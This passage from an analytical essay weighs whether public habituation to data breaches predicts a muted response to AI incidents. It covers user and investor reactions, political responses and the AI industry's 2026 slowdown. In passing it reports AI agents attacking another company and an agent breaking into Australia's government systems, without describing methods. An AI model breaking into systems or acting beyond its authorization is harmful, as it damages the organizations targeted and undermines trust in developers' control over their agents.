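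Researchers could also compare similar incidents in the existing database. In January 2026, Simon Mylius of MIT and colleagues released a tool that uses a language model to sort the database's reports by type and severity. They have not yet fully validated it, but if it works, researchers could compare press coverage of, for example, moderately severe agent incidents in successive years. Such comparisons are hard to find for data breaches, even after two decades.

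### The best case for the precedent

The precedent is most convincing for ordinary users of AI. Breach victims had their own data exposed, and the law often required the company to notify them by letter. Most still remained customers, and few did anything difficult to protect themselves. When an AI agent attacks another company, the typical ChatGPT user loses nothing, receives no letter and still has a useful chatbot, and so has even less reason to leave than breach victims did.

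Users can also react weakly to an AI incident for different reasons. A worried user may think leaving is pointless because every developer has incidents, while a less worried one may have noticed that earlier incidents did them no harm. A campaign that addressed only one of these reasons would not change the minds of users who hold the other.

Political responses to breaches were often limited too. After the Equifax breach, Congress made credit freezes free, which helps victims protect themselves but doesn't stop a bureau from collecting their data. A serious AI incident might likewise lead to faster disclosure or compensation for victims without restricting what developers build. Going further would take more than public concern. Australia's parliament acted within weeks partly because a draft law already existed.

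### The best case against it

Critics of the comparison can argue that the evidence for habituation is weak even for data breaches, which makes it a poor basis for expecting the public to grow numb to AI incidents. There is a lot of evidence that customers stay after a breach and that investors expect little damage, but not much that either group reacts less because it has seen many breaches before. South Koreans left KT in large numbers after a year of bad news about other companies, and regulators imposed larger fines as breaches became more familiar.

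AI incidents can also be more informative than data breaches. Medibank's customers could learn almost nothing about their own risk from the theft of Home Depot customers' card numbers. When an AI agent shows a new ability, everyone has a reason to revise their expectations, including people who have never dealt with its developer, because rival systems may soon be able to do the same. Repeated incidents needn't weaken people's response if each one reveals something new.

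The AI industry's reaction in 2026 fits this argument. A researcher resigned, the heads of leading AI companies endorsed a slowdown, and OpenAI paused training its most capable models. By contrast, it is hard to think of a breached retailer whose chief executive asked the whole industry to collect less data. These AI insiders knew far more about the technology than most voters and had seen many earlier failures in testing, yet they became more alarmed.

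This argument also applies to the public only if people treat an incident as evidence about what later systems could do, and not just as one company's mistake. Menon and Zhang's readers accepted that automation might arrive sooner without wanting different policies, so new information about AI doesn't automatically change what people demand. Governments may need less persuading when an agent breaks into their own systems, as happened to Australia.
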